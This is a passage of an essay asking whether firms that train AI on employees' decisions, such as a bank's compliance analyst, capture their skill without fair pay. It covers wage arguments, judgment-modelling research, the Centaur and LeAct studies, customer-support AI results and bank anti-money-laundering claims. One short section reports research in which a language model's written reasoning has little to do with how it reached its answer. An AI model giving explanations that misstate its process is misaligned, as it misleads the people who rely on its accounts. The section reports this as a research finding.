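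Companies don't accept that copying is harmless when the know-how is their own. In *Customer data for AI use* (2026), Brown, a lawyer, imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI supplier twenty years of equipment failure records. The supplier removes every name and serial number, but its system can still learn how the manufacturer tells an ordinary fault from an early sign of a serious one. In *The enterprise AI legal issue you probably are not thinking about yet* (2026), Brown adds that a customer can get all its data back and still leave something valuable with the supplier. A multinational consumer goods firm told the Institute for the Future of Work that handing over its operational data to AI suppliers was an "existential threat". These companies would still have their data and know-how, but they worry that somebody else would have the know-how too. An analyst has the same reason to worry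 about her employer.

But a fall in the price of a skill is not always a wrong. If a local college trained 500 new analysts, Marta's pay might drop, and few people would say the college owed her compensation. Her bank could also buy a model that another bank had trained on its own analysts' files, which might lower her pay just as much. Marta has something at stake when her bank copies her skill, because the skill becomes less scarce, but critics still have to show that the bank used her own work without paying fairly for it.

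### What the wage covers

Defenders reply that an analyst's wage already includes payment for the use of her decisions in training a model. Economists have long argued that dangerous or unpleasant jobs must pay more to attract people, and they call the extra pay a compensating differential. If analysts dislike having a model trained on their cases, banks that train one will have to offer more money or better conditions, and the analysts who stay have accepted the terms.

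In the companies' version of this argument, as Rättzén gives it, the employer provides training, tools and pay, and receives the worker's output in return. The employer also pays for the systems that collect the data, so companies may argue that workers who ask for a further share are free-riding on that investment. Contract law supports the employer, because it requires each party to give something of value but does not require the exchange to be equal. Rättzén thinks pay probably reflects some use of the output as data, particularly where producing data is the main part of the job.

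Ajunwa describes workers in Kenya whose main job was to label offensive text so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT to avoid it. They were hired to produce those labels, so their wage covered the training data, but it was as little as $1.32 an hour. Even when a wage plainly covers the data, it may not be a fair price.

Marta's labels are a by-product of her job. A compensating differential, or extra pay for a job's drawback, works only if workers know about the drawback when they take the job. An analyst hired in 2010 could hardly have asked for more money because a language model might one day learn from her notes. Even recent recruits may not know that AI could learn from their work. In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time workers in the US. While 75% said they had read or heard a lot about AI tools, only 9.5% correctly answered all three questions about how much AI depends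 on examples of human work.

Some people want more for their data once they know companies can train AI on it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the study, with 971 participants. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of what workers do, and the rest watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey data. In the informed group, 41% refused, compared with 25% in the other. This is decent evidence that people who don't know about the training undervalue their data by their own standards. The stakes were small and the participants were online survey takers, so the study doesn't show how much more a bank's analysts would want.

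Defenders can point out that wages can change. Marta can ask for a raise next year, and people who apply for her job now may have read about Meta. This makes the wage argument stronger for new contracts, and it should get stronger as more people learn about the practice.

It helps less with staff whose files the bank has already used. In Cullen and colleagues' model, the firm and the worker cannot agree today on next year's wage. Marta therefore bargains over next year's pay after the AI exists, when the bank needs her less. She could have asked for payment before the training, but afterwards she is asking to be paid for something the bank already has.

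Even an employer who wanted to pay workers for these records would struggle to set the amount. The Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* notes that one person's contribution to an AI system may be hard to measure and even harder to write into a contract. This is also a problem for those who defend the practice, because if nobody can work out what the records are worth, it is hard to be confident that wages already cover their value.

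### Cheaper and more consistent decisions

The café owner had to find an invoice because the bank's software could not distinguish the sale of a coffee machine from money laundering. Most alerts are false alarms, so a better model would spare many honest customers the trouble and leave analysts more time to investigate real criminals. It could also apply the same standard in every branch, while two analysts might treat the same payment differently. New analysts could draw on years of their colleagues' cases from their first day.

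Companies make similar claims about customer service. Rättzén quotes the Swedish payments firm Klarna, which said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees and cut the average time to resolve a query from eleven minutes to two, with customers as satisfied as before. These are Klarna's own figures, and they don't show how much of the assistant's ability came from records of its staff's work.

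A consistent model also repeats its mistakes. If one analyst wrongly accepts a certain kind of invoice, her colleagues may still catch the error, but a model that has learned to accept it will do so in every branch.

If the public does benefit, that is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't follow that the analysts should contribute to it for nothing. A government that takes land for a railway normally compensates the owner, however useful the railway is. If the model saves the bank a lot of money, the bank can pay its analysts a share and customers will still get better decisions. Public benefit is a reason not to pay the analysts only if the payments, or the legal uncertainty around them, would stop firms from building such systems. Rättzén warns that excessive claims could deter or slow automation.

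Refusing to pay could also reduce the benefit. Chen expects workers who resent being copied to share less knowledge with colleagues and put less effort into learning new skills. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers who know about the training hold back some of what they know to protect their future wages. Under some conditions the loss exceeds what the AI adds, and even the firm is worse off than without the technology. Such a firm would do better to promise not to train on its workers' records. This is a theoretical result, and it depends on how easily workers can withhold knowledge. Marta has to close her alerts and give a verdict on each one, but she could shorten her two lines to "invoice checked", which would teach a model much less.

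## Does a model trained on decisions learn the reasoning behind them?

The critics' argument works only if Marta's records contain some of her ability to judge alerts (premise 2) and training transfers that ability to the bank's model (premise 3). A defender can answer that the model learns which alerts she closes but not why. Imitation learning rewards a model for matching her verdict, however it reaches that verdict.

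### Two analysts, one set of files

Suppose Marta has a colleague, Jonas. Marta closes an alert if the customer's paperwork explains the payment. Jonas closes it if the customer has been with the bank for more than five years, because he thinks launderers rarely wait that long. They reviewed the same 400 alerts and made the same decision on each. In 380, a long-standing customer sent a matching invoice, and both closed the alert. In the other 20, a new customer sent nothing that explained the payment, and both escalated.

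Then a shop that has banked there for twelve years receives €9,400 and sends an invoice naming a different payer. Marta escalates the case and Jonas closes it.

A simple model shows why the files cannot predict this split. Let D be 1 if the paperwork matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let L be 1 if the customer is long-standing and 0 if not. The model gives each alert a score,

s = −3 + w₁D + w₂L

and turns it into a probability of closing, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the paperwork and the customer's history count. In the 400 alerts D and L are always equal, so the model's predictions there depend only on the sum of the two weights.

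| Weights | Matching invoice, old customer | No invoice, new customer | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 6, w₂ = 0 (like Marta) | 95% close | 5% close | 5% close |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 6 (like Jonas) | 95% close | 5% close | 95% close |
| w₁ = 3, w₂ = 3 | 95% close | 5% close | 50% close |

All three models fit the files equally well, and another 4,000 alerts of the same two kinds would not distinguish between them. Which one the bank gets depends on the training method. A common method penalises large weights and would produce the model with weights of 3 and 3. That model matches every decision both analysts have made, but it gives even odds on the shop, where each analyst would reach a definite decision.

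Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because several explanations fit the data equally well. Real files are more varied than these, which helps. Among thousands of alerts, some long-standing customer will have sent bad paperwork, and every such case rules out some of the explanations. A log of screen activity would help more, since it would show Marta opening the invoice and Jonas ignoring it. But a real alert has dozens of recorded details instead of two, so many more rules fit the same verdicts. And a new laundering method is, almost by definition, a combination of facts that the files do not contain.

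### Formulas that predict a judge

Psychologists ran into this problem when they began fitting formulas to experts' judgements. The usual formula was a weighted sum, which multiplies each piece of information by a number representing its importance and adds the results. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that such a formula can predict an expert's judgements very well without establishing how the expert thinks.

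Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. The formula explains much about both minerals, but not the difference between them. In his mathematical example, a judge bases verdicts on two scores, X and Y, and the verdicts fit the formula X + Y. They fit √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, because the two formulas always give the same number for positive scores, but calculating them by hand takes different steps. He concluded that even perfect prediction would not entitle researchers to say they had discovered the mental process. This did not trouble him much, because he thought a formula that predicts well describes judgment well enough for scientific purposes.

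Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether the formula could replace the person it came from. He reused data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics on 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The data included the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used only these scores to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He built this model of the judge without using the true diagnoses.

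He then measured how well the clinicians' and models' ratings correlated with the actual diagnoses. In the numbers below, 0 means the ratings were useless and 1 would be perfect.

| | Clinicians | Models of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of the 29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 ratings pooled | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. When Goldberg built the models from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate than their clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

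### How a copy can beat the original

A formula derived from nothing but a clinician's ratings seems to have no way of knowing more than the clinician. Goldberg explained the result with the lens-model equation, which other psychologists had developed in the 1960s to break a judge's accuracy into parts:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- Re is how well the best possible weighted sum of the available information predicts the truth. It measures how predictable the world is from that information.
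- Rs is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge. It falls below 1 if the judge is inconsistent, or follows a pattern that no weighted sum can express.
- G is how closely the weighted sum that fits the judge agrees with the one that fits the truth. A judge who gives each fact roughly its proper importance has a high G.
- C is whether the rest of the judge's behaviour, the part that the weighted sum misses, has any connection with the part of the truth that a weighted sum misses.

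If the judge's departures from the formula are pure noise, caused by tiredness or distraction, then C is 0 and the judge's accuracy is G × Re × Rs. The model of the judge always follows its own formula, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re. If G = 0.9, Re = 0.7 and the judge's Rs = 0.8, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the model's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The model has no insight that the judge lacks, but it is more accurate because it gives the same answer to the same case every time.

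In Goldberg's data, the average clinician had G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Inconsistency lowered that clinician's accuracy by about 0.07, and the C term raised it by about 0.05. So the clinicians did know something that their models didn't capture, but the models were more accurate because the gain from consistency was slightly larger. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings removed most of the noise and kept the shared insight, which is why the averaged ratings were more accurate than the model of them. Today's neural networks are not limited to weighted sums and could learn some of what Goldberg's formulas left out.

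In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that Goldberg describes, people learned by trial and error to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour. The experimenters made the correct answer depend on combinations of features, so no weighted sum of the features could be the right rule. One learner's judgements reached a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, and a weighted sum fitted to those judgements reached 0.89. The weighted sum was more accurate than the learner, even though it misrepresented the rule and probably the learner's reasoning.

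These models do learn how much importance a judge gives to each fact, even when the judge is wrong about it, though they leave out the judge's day-to-day inconsistency. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the simulation will share it too. The clinicians in this dataset had such a misconception. In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) compared their weights with those that best fitted the actual diagnoses and found that they gave signs of illness far too much importance.

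This supports premise 3 fairly well. Goldberg pointed out that a model is cheaper than an expert and frees the expert to do other work, and he quoted colleagues who wanted the human "replaced by his own strategy". But the clinicians' job was easier to copy than Marta's. They received the same 11 measures for every patient, while she has to decide what to look at and whom to ask. Their judgments were also not very accurate, which left a lot of noise for a formula to remove.

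### Inferring the reasons from the action

Goldberg's formulas made no attempt to recover anyone's reasons. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, do attempt it. Their method starts from situations and an expert's action in each, with no record of why the expert acted, and treats the missing reasoning as a hidden quantity to infer. It trains a language model, the "student", as follows:

1. Show the student a situation together with a rough summary of what the expert did, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls" in poker, and ask it to explain why that was the best choice. Collect eight explanations.
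2. Score each explanation by how much it helps the student to arrive at the expert's action. The score is log p(action | situation, explanation) − log p(action | situation), where the second term comes from the student's own unaided attempts at the problem.
3. Throw away every explanation with a score of zero or less, and keep the best two of the others.
4. Train the student to produce the surviving explanations, followed by the expert's action, when it sees the situation alone.
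5. Repeat with the improved student. Yang and colleagues ran three rounds.

If the student gave "dismiss" a 20% chance of being Marta's verdict, and a 60% chance after reading an explanation, that explanation would score log 3, or about 1.1. An explanation that lowered the chance to 15% would score about −0.3 and be discarded.

The student was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. Yang and colleagues trained it on 80,000 situations from a simplified form of poker that has about a billion, then measured how far its choices strayed from the expert's on 20,000 others. The distance was 0.0019, compared with 0.0145 for a copy trained on the actions without explanations. When the two played each other, the one trained with explanations won by a small but clear margin. In a simulated cube-stacking task, on 20 problems that the training examples did not solve, it put 58% of the cubes in place, compared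 with 40% for plain imitation.

The explanations helped less in a harder test, where the student had to play with card ranks it had never seen. In this smaller poker game, it learned from hands with five of the ranks and then played with five others. With explanations, it made a third of the error of plain imitation, but about twenty times the error it made when trained on all the ranks. In the smallest game, which had 4,032 situations, explanations brought no advantage because the student could memorise the answers.

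For premise 2, who the experts were matters more than the scores. In the cube-stacking task, the expert examples were recorded attempts by large language models. In the poker games, the experts were programs that calculate how often to bet or fold. These programs don't produce reasons in words, so the poker explanations that survived the filter were useful without being the expert's own. The filter tested whether an explanation helped the student, and in poker there was no expert explanation to compare it with.

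A bank that applied the method to Marta's bare verdicts would get the same kind of explanations. For the 380 closed alerts, "the invoice matches" and "this is an old customer" would both make her verdict more probable, so the filter would have no basis for selecting the true one. Like plain imitation, the method also assumes the expert is right, so if Marta wrongly closed an alert, the student would still search for a reason why she was correct.

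### Centaur

The largest attempt to train a language model on human decisions comes from psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, which they built by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. The training data was more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments, in which volunteers chose between slot machines, gambled, memorised letters and sorted objects into categories. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's and took about five days on a single chip.

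Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. On average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training gave it 56%, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for each experiment gave it 57%. Centaur beat those specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat them when the experimenters told participants a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a game had three options, although the training data included only games with two options or more than three. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the training also made the model's internal activity a better predictor of people's brain scans, though nobody had trained it on brain data.

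These are strong results for predicting behaviour, but it is disputed whether they show anything about thinking. So far, the critics have the stronger case.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. In one of their tasks, a player chooses between two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap without warning. A model that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice does well with a sensible player, because it goes wrong only around the moment when the player switches. But if the model played the game itself, it would never switch. Similarly, in compliance, if 95 of every 100 alerts are false alarms, a program that always predicts "dismiss" can be right about Marta's decisions 95% of the time without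 having learned anything from her.

When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play that game alone, it switched less reliably than people do, and in some runs it never switched. They also tested it on an exploration game, where people try uncertain options more often if they have many turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's scores and exploration in this game were close to human, but Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur the way it affects people. The two groups measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement.

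*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure. People played a game with four buttons, three of which flashed red half the time and one 90% of the time. They pressed buttons for between two and 15 rounds, then named the one they thought was biased. Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, where guessing gives 25% and perfect play about 68%. Centaur models did little better than guessing and no better than comparable Llama models. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of strategy to every player. Centaur's choices looked like those of someone who forgets the early evidence and hardly uses the rest when answering, which was very different from how the people played.

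This does not prove that training on human choices can never transmit a strategy. Centaur's base model dates from 2024 and is poor at the task, so it may have been unable to carry out the human strategy even if the training data contained it. But stronger models in the same study show that a model can match people's scores without using their method. The best of them, when allowed to reason at length, named the right button about as often as people did. People were better at choosing which button to press next but lost most of their accuracy when drawing the final conclusion, while the models chose less well and then drew almost perfect conclusions from the buttons they had pressed.

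Other critics object to the idea behind Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds that it relies on its outputs resembling people's, while the process that produces them departs from what theories of human learning require. Centaur has still been useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), theories that researchers derived from its simulated choices held up when they tested them on people. However, the task was similar to one in Centaur's training data, and the paper recommends returning to human participants for less similar tasks.

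Centaur learned from crowds, but the critics' complaint concerns individuals. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete up to six decision tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. The model predicted choices slightly better than Centaur did, and its predictions got worse when the researchers no longer gave it the right person's choices. For choices involving risk or delay, it gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 49% after seeing how they had behaved in a different type of task, compared with Centaur's 45%. A record of decisions therefore does preserve something personal that carries over to other decisions. Asano and colleagues found tendencies inside the model, such as a taste for exploring. Marta's caution about invoices might leave a similar trace, but that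 would be much less than her reasoning for being cautious.

### What written reasons add

If verdicts are ambiguous, the obvious remedy is to record reasons too. Marta's note, "invoice matches amount and payer", would rule out the model that decides by the customer's history. It remains to be seen how far anyone should trust such notes, and whether they improve a model in practice.

People are unreliable at explaining their own judgements. In a 1977 review in Psychological Review, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a choice are often offering a plausible theory about it instead of reporting what went on in their minds. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen on quality, and when asked about the position, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

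Hoffman had seen signs of the same thing. He asked two judges, who had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts about each, to divide 100 points among the facts by importance. One judge's points agreed closely with the weights in the formula that fitted the judge's estimates. The other judge's points differed greatly from the weights for three of the nine facts, although the formula predicted this judge's estimates almost perfectly. A psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores described an elaborate method, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman turned that description into a formula, which correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, slightly less than the 0.91 of a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suspected that people like to think they are more complex than they are, but admitted that he was generalising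 from a single psychologist.

Language models have a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model after every sentence of its written reasoning and made it answer immediately. Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer at some point on only 32% of questions. On the rest, it ended with the answer it would have given before writing any reasoning. If a bank has a model write the rationale for a decision, the steps may look careful but have had little to do with even the model's own answer.

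Whether rationales help a model learn depends on the task. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained a model on 18 tasks twice, once with answers alone and once with a written rationale before each answer. With rationales, accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Harder tasks benefited more. The model trained with rationales usually estimated its chance of being right more accurately, which would matter to a bank deciding which alerts to pass to a person.

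Zhu and colleagues used rationales written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and kept only those that led to the correct answer. These rationales could contain only what GPT-3.5 could work out from the question. Marta's two lines can contain things that appear nowhere else in the file, such as her finding that the payment had no link to the earlier alert. Her notes might therefore be more useful than these results suggest, even if they are an incomplete account of how she decided. Judging by the 18 tasks, they would probably help most with complicated escalations and little with routine false alarms.

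### What "captures thinking" could mean

People who say that AI captures workers' thinking may mean only that the model gives the same verdicts as the workers. There is strong evidence that models can do this when new cases resemble old ones and the file contains what the worker looked at. Goldberg's formulas matched workers' verdicts using a few dozen patients and simple arithmetic.

A stronger claim is that the model would act as the worker would in kinds of cases it has not seen. The evidence for this is mixed. Centaur handled new stories and altered games but fell to near chance in a game that required several steps of inference. LeAct's students handled unseen poker hands well if the hands were of a familiar kind. The further a new case is from the training data, the less reason there is to expect the model to agree with the worker, and nobody has a good way to measure that distance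 in advance for a bank's alerts.

The strongest claim is that the model goes through the same process as the worker, so that Marta's reasons are in some sense inside it. None of this research shows that, and no number of matching verdicts could. Testing it would take experiments that distinguish it from rival explanations, such as giving Marta and the model the shop's alert with one fact changed at a time, along with some study of what happens inside the model.

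Premises 2 and 3 do not need the strongest claim. Premise 2 says only that the records contain some of Marta's *ability*. The weights that Goldberg extracted from his clinicians were an ability in a plain sense, because they gave usable answers for patients he had left out when he built the models. For premise 3, it is enough that the formula could still be used for diagnosis after the clinician left. Defenders who say that the bank has kept only the verdicts it paid for are wrong, because verdicts contain some of the ability used to reach them. But critics who say that it has taken Marta's thinking are claiming more than anyone has shown. They could more safely say that the bank has acquired a working substitute for part of her judgement, built from her decisions and perhaps relying on reasons she would not recognise.

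## What firms gained from training AI on their staff's decisions

A model that matches Marta's decisions on old alerts is useful to her bank only if it also helps with new ones. The most detailed evidence that this kind of training benefits firms comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support workers while their employer, a large American software company, gave some of them an AI assistant trained on the company's past customer chats.

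The workers answered text-chat questions from small businesses in the United States, often about payroll or tax. A chat took about 40 minutes, and the workers spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Almost nine in ten of them were outside the US, mainly in the Philippines.

### Training on the best workers' chats

An outside supplier built the assistant by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on the company's chats. It labelled the chats with their results, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. It also made the chats of top performers count for more in training. In terms of the imitation-learning formula, each case gets a weight w:

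maximise Σᵢ wᵢ log p_θ(replyᵢ | chatᵢ)

Top performers tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution. In an invented example, 100 chats open with the same complaint. Ordinary workers handle 80 of them and start with a question in 20. Top performers handle the other 20 and start with a question in 16. If every chat counts equally, the model gives asking first a 36% probability. If each top performer's chat counts four times, the probability rises to 52.5% (84 out of 160), and asking first becomes the more likely suggestion.

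The supplier then trained the model further to favor empathetic replies that pointed to the right documentation. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to the company's technical pages. Workers could send, edit or ignore these suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

### The roll-out and its results

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure the assistant's effect because the company introduced it slowly, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people taught these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. In an average team, 5% of workers had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021, so the researchers could compare colleagues who did the same job in the same month with and without it.

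The calculation treats a worker's output in a given month as the sum of the worker's usual level, the effect of that month, the effect of experience, and an extra amount β if the worker has the assistant. The estimated β was 0.30 more solved problems per hour, a 15% gain on the starting average of 1.97. A comparison that ignored differences between individual workers gave 24%, partly because the people who got the assistant were already faster. Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomized experiment. A small pilot that did assign workers at random produced similar results, but the company kept no information on its control group.

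The gains varied widely with workers' skill. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The top group also solved a slightly smaller share of its customers' problems and got slightly lower ratings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the AI's suggestions distracted these workers, or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work.

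Newcomers gained the most time. After two months, those who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour, a level that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

### Did the experts' skill really spread?

The assistant could have helped weaker workers by improving their English, without passing on anybody's expertise. GPT-3 could write fluent English before the supplier trained it on any chats, and most of these workers were outside the US, writing to Americans. The workers' English did become more idiomatic, and the improvement was larger in the Philippines than in the US.

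Other results are harder to explain by fluency alone. The assistant occasionally had outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, workers who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, while those who had used it for only a month lost most of the benefit. The gain lasted only among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that workers had learned something they could use without the assistant.

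The researchers also compared the wording of chats, using a score on which 1 means the chats are identical in meaning. The chats of high-skilled and low-skilled workers scored 0.55 against each other without the assistant and 0.61 with it. This is a fair-sized rise, since even a high-skilled worker's own chats from before and after the assistant scored only 0.67. The low-skilled workers changed their writing more, so they probably moved towards the high-skilled workers. Changes in what customers asked about could also affect the score, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

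The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. An archive that pools problems each worker meets only occasionally would be expected to help in this way, but links to the documentation could have had a similar effect. To isolate what the experts contributed, the supplier would have had to give another group a second assistant built without the experts' chats, or with everyone's chats weighted equally.

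Even so, the most likely reading is that some skill did move, part of it to other people. This complicates premise 3 of the critics' argument, that training moves a worker's ability into something the employer owns. The employer got its assistant, but some junior workers also became better at the job and could take that improvement elsewhere.

### Who was paid for it

The researchers had no data on individual pay. Workers earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, which managers estimated at 20 to 40% of take-home pay. The managers thought the assistant had helped some workers earn larger bonuses. They warned, though, that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them, much as Taylor's employers cut their rates.

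The top performers had the least to gain. Their chats were the most valuable training material, but their output per hour barely changed, so their chances of a bigger bonus barely changed either. Some of the staff worked for outsourcing firms, and chats by those firms' best workers improved an assistant the firms did not own.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. Customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often, and new recruits were less likely to leave. The researchers remark that top performers are now worth more to the firm because they produce training data as well as solve problems. They suggest that pay schemes that reward workers for contributing to the model could become important.

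The researchers also give a business reason for this. The supplier kept training the assistant on top performers' chats while they accepted more and more of its suggestions, so later versions could end up learning from earlier ones. The researchers saw no decline in quality during the study, but it covered only the first months of use.

### What banks and their suppliers report

In compliance review, a system trained on past verdicts usually scores each new alert by how closely it resembles those that analysts escalated. The bank automatically closes alerts below a certain score and sends the rest to people.

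The results that companies advertise depend heavily on the choice of cut-off. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 involve laundered money. With a low cut-off, the system closes 6,000 alerts, including 20 of the 500. With a higher one, it closes 8,000, including 60 of the 500. The bank can announce that the same model cut its workload by 60% or by 80%. The second figure sounds better, but the higher cut-off misses three times as many laundering cases.

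Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for fighting financial crime, has announced this kind of reduction, saying that early testers cut their work on sanctions alerts by more than 80%, according to *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* in the trade publication PYMNTS. The article gives no number for missed matches. Sanctions alerts are also simpler than Marta's case, because the main question is often whether a customer is the person on a list or only shares the name.

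HSBC's claim is more informative because it covers both kinds of error. PYMNTS reports that the bank credited a Google system with 60% fewer false alarms and two to four times as many confirmed suspicious cases as its previous model. The comparison is with older software, not with analysts. PYMNTS doesn't report how much the system learned from analysts' verdicts or how HSBC confirmed the cases.

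Revolut, a financial technology company with 75 million customers, makes the boldest claim. Its US chief executive, Cetin Duransoy, told a conference in Washington that AI does "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions", according to American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says*. He gave no error rates at the conference and did not describe the test. A statistically significant difference can be small. If Revolut compared 200,000 decisions by AI with 200,000 by people, and the AI was right 96% of the time and the people 95.8%, the difference would be statistically significant.

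More figures came in December 2026 from Nebius, the company whose computers run Revolut's AI agents. *Nebius CMO says Revolut’s AI agents now handle 2 million anti-money-laundering tasks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a talk by its marketing chief, Lindsey Irvine, in a session that Nebius itself presented. She said that a money-laundering investigation used to pass through six human steps and now has "one human in the loop". This probably means one human step per case, since one employee checking all two million tasks a month would have to check more than three every second of the working day.

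Irvine also said that the agents had raised the precision of Revolut's fraud predictions by more than 21%. Precision is the share of a system's warnings that are correct. She could have meant a relative increase or an increase in percentage points, so precision that started at 50% could have risen to about 60.5% or about 71%. She did not give the starting point or the share of frauds that the agents miss.

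It is also unclear how much Revolut's analysts contributed to any of this. Irvine said the company trained the models on "its own data". Revolut has said it trains its own models on its "global operational data", which could mean mainly customers' transactions.

### Why closed alerts are a poor teacher

The software company knew whether each chat had solved the customer's problem, so it could identify its best workers and give their chats more weight in training. A bank rarely has comparable information about whether its analysts' decisions were right. If it ranked analysts by how fast they finish their cases, it might give the most weight to those who investigate least.

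Suppose that in the same 10,000 alerts, with 500 real cases, the analysts escalate 500 alerts but only 350 of those are real. The other 150 launderers are in the files as closed cases. The bank then tests two models against its files:

| | Alerts escalated | Agree with the analysts | Really laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the analysts | 500 | 500 | 350 |
| Better model | 500 | 350 | 450 |

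The better model finds every case the analysts found and 100 more, but those 100 count as mistakes when the model is scored against the files. If the bank picked the model that agreed most with past decisions, it would choose the copy. Any claim that AI beats human reviewers, such as Duransoy's, therefore has to be checked against something other than the reviewers' own verdicts, for instance a second, more thorough investigation of the same alerts.

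A model that follows the majority drops occasional slips, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did, but it repeats a common mistake in every case. If the bank's training course has led analysts to wrongly close four in five alerts of a certain type, the model will close all of them, including the one in five that analysts used to escalate through luck or stubbornness.

Because most alerts are false alarms, the model also has few examples of real laundering to learn from. If the 500 real cases among the 10,000 alerts involve 20 laundering methods, the model has about 25 examples of each, minus the ones that analysts missed.

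A bank may never learn which suspicious customers it missed, so its own files can leave out a lot. In November 2026 a Milan court put Revolut's Italian operations under supervision for a year because of weak controls against money laundering. According to The Straits Times' *Italian court places Revolut unit under supervision over money laundering* (2026), Revolut had filed no reports on 24 suspects about whom its competitors had filed 265. A model trained only on Revolut's records would have learned to treat those 24 as ordinary customers. The order is not a criminal charge, and it doesn't show that AI caused the failures, some of which may be older than the AI agents.

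### Replaying 104 reviews

Before reaching a verdict, a reviewer spends most of a review deciding whether the file contains enough to judge the case or whether to ask for more. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly at the payments company Ant International, tests whether language models make that choice as professionals do. Its FinRisk-Ask test uses 104 completed reviews from a company's risk department, with identifying details removed. The researchers divided them into 680 points at which the reviewer either asked for more evidence or went on without it.

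Marta's alert would supply at least two such points. At the first, just before she writes to the café owner, the model sees only the payment and the customer's profile. It must answer "proceed" or "ask", and if it asks, it must make one specific request. Marta asked, so asking counts as agreement. The researchers then compare the request with evidence that turned up later in the real file and that experts have confirmed was missing and relevant at the time. Asking for proof of what the café had sold would earn full marks, and a vague question about the business perhaps half. At the second point, the invoice is in the file, and the model should proceed.

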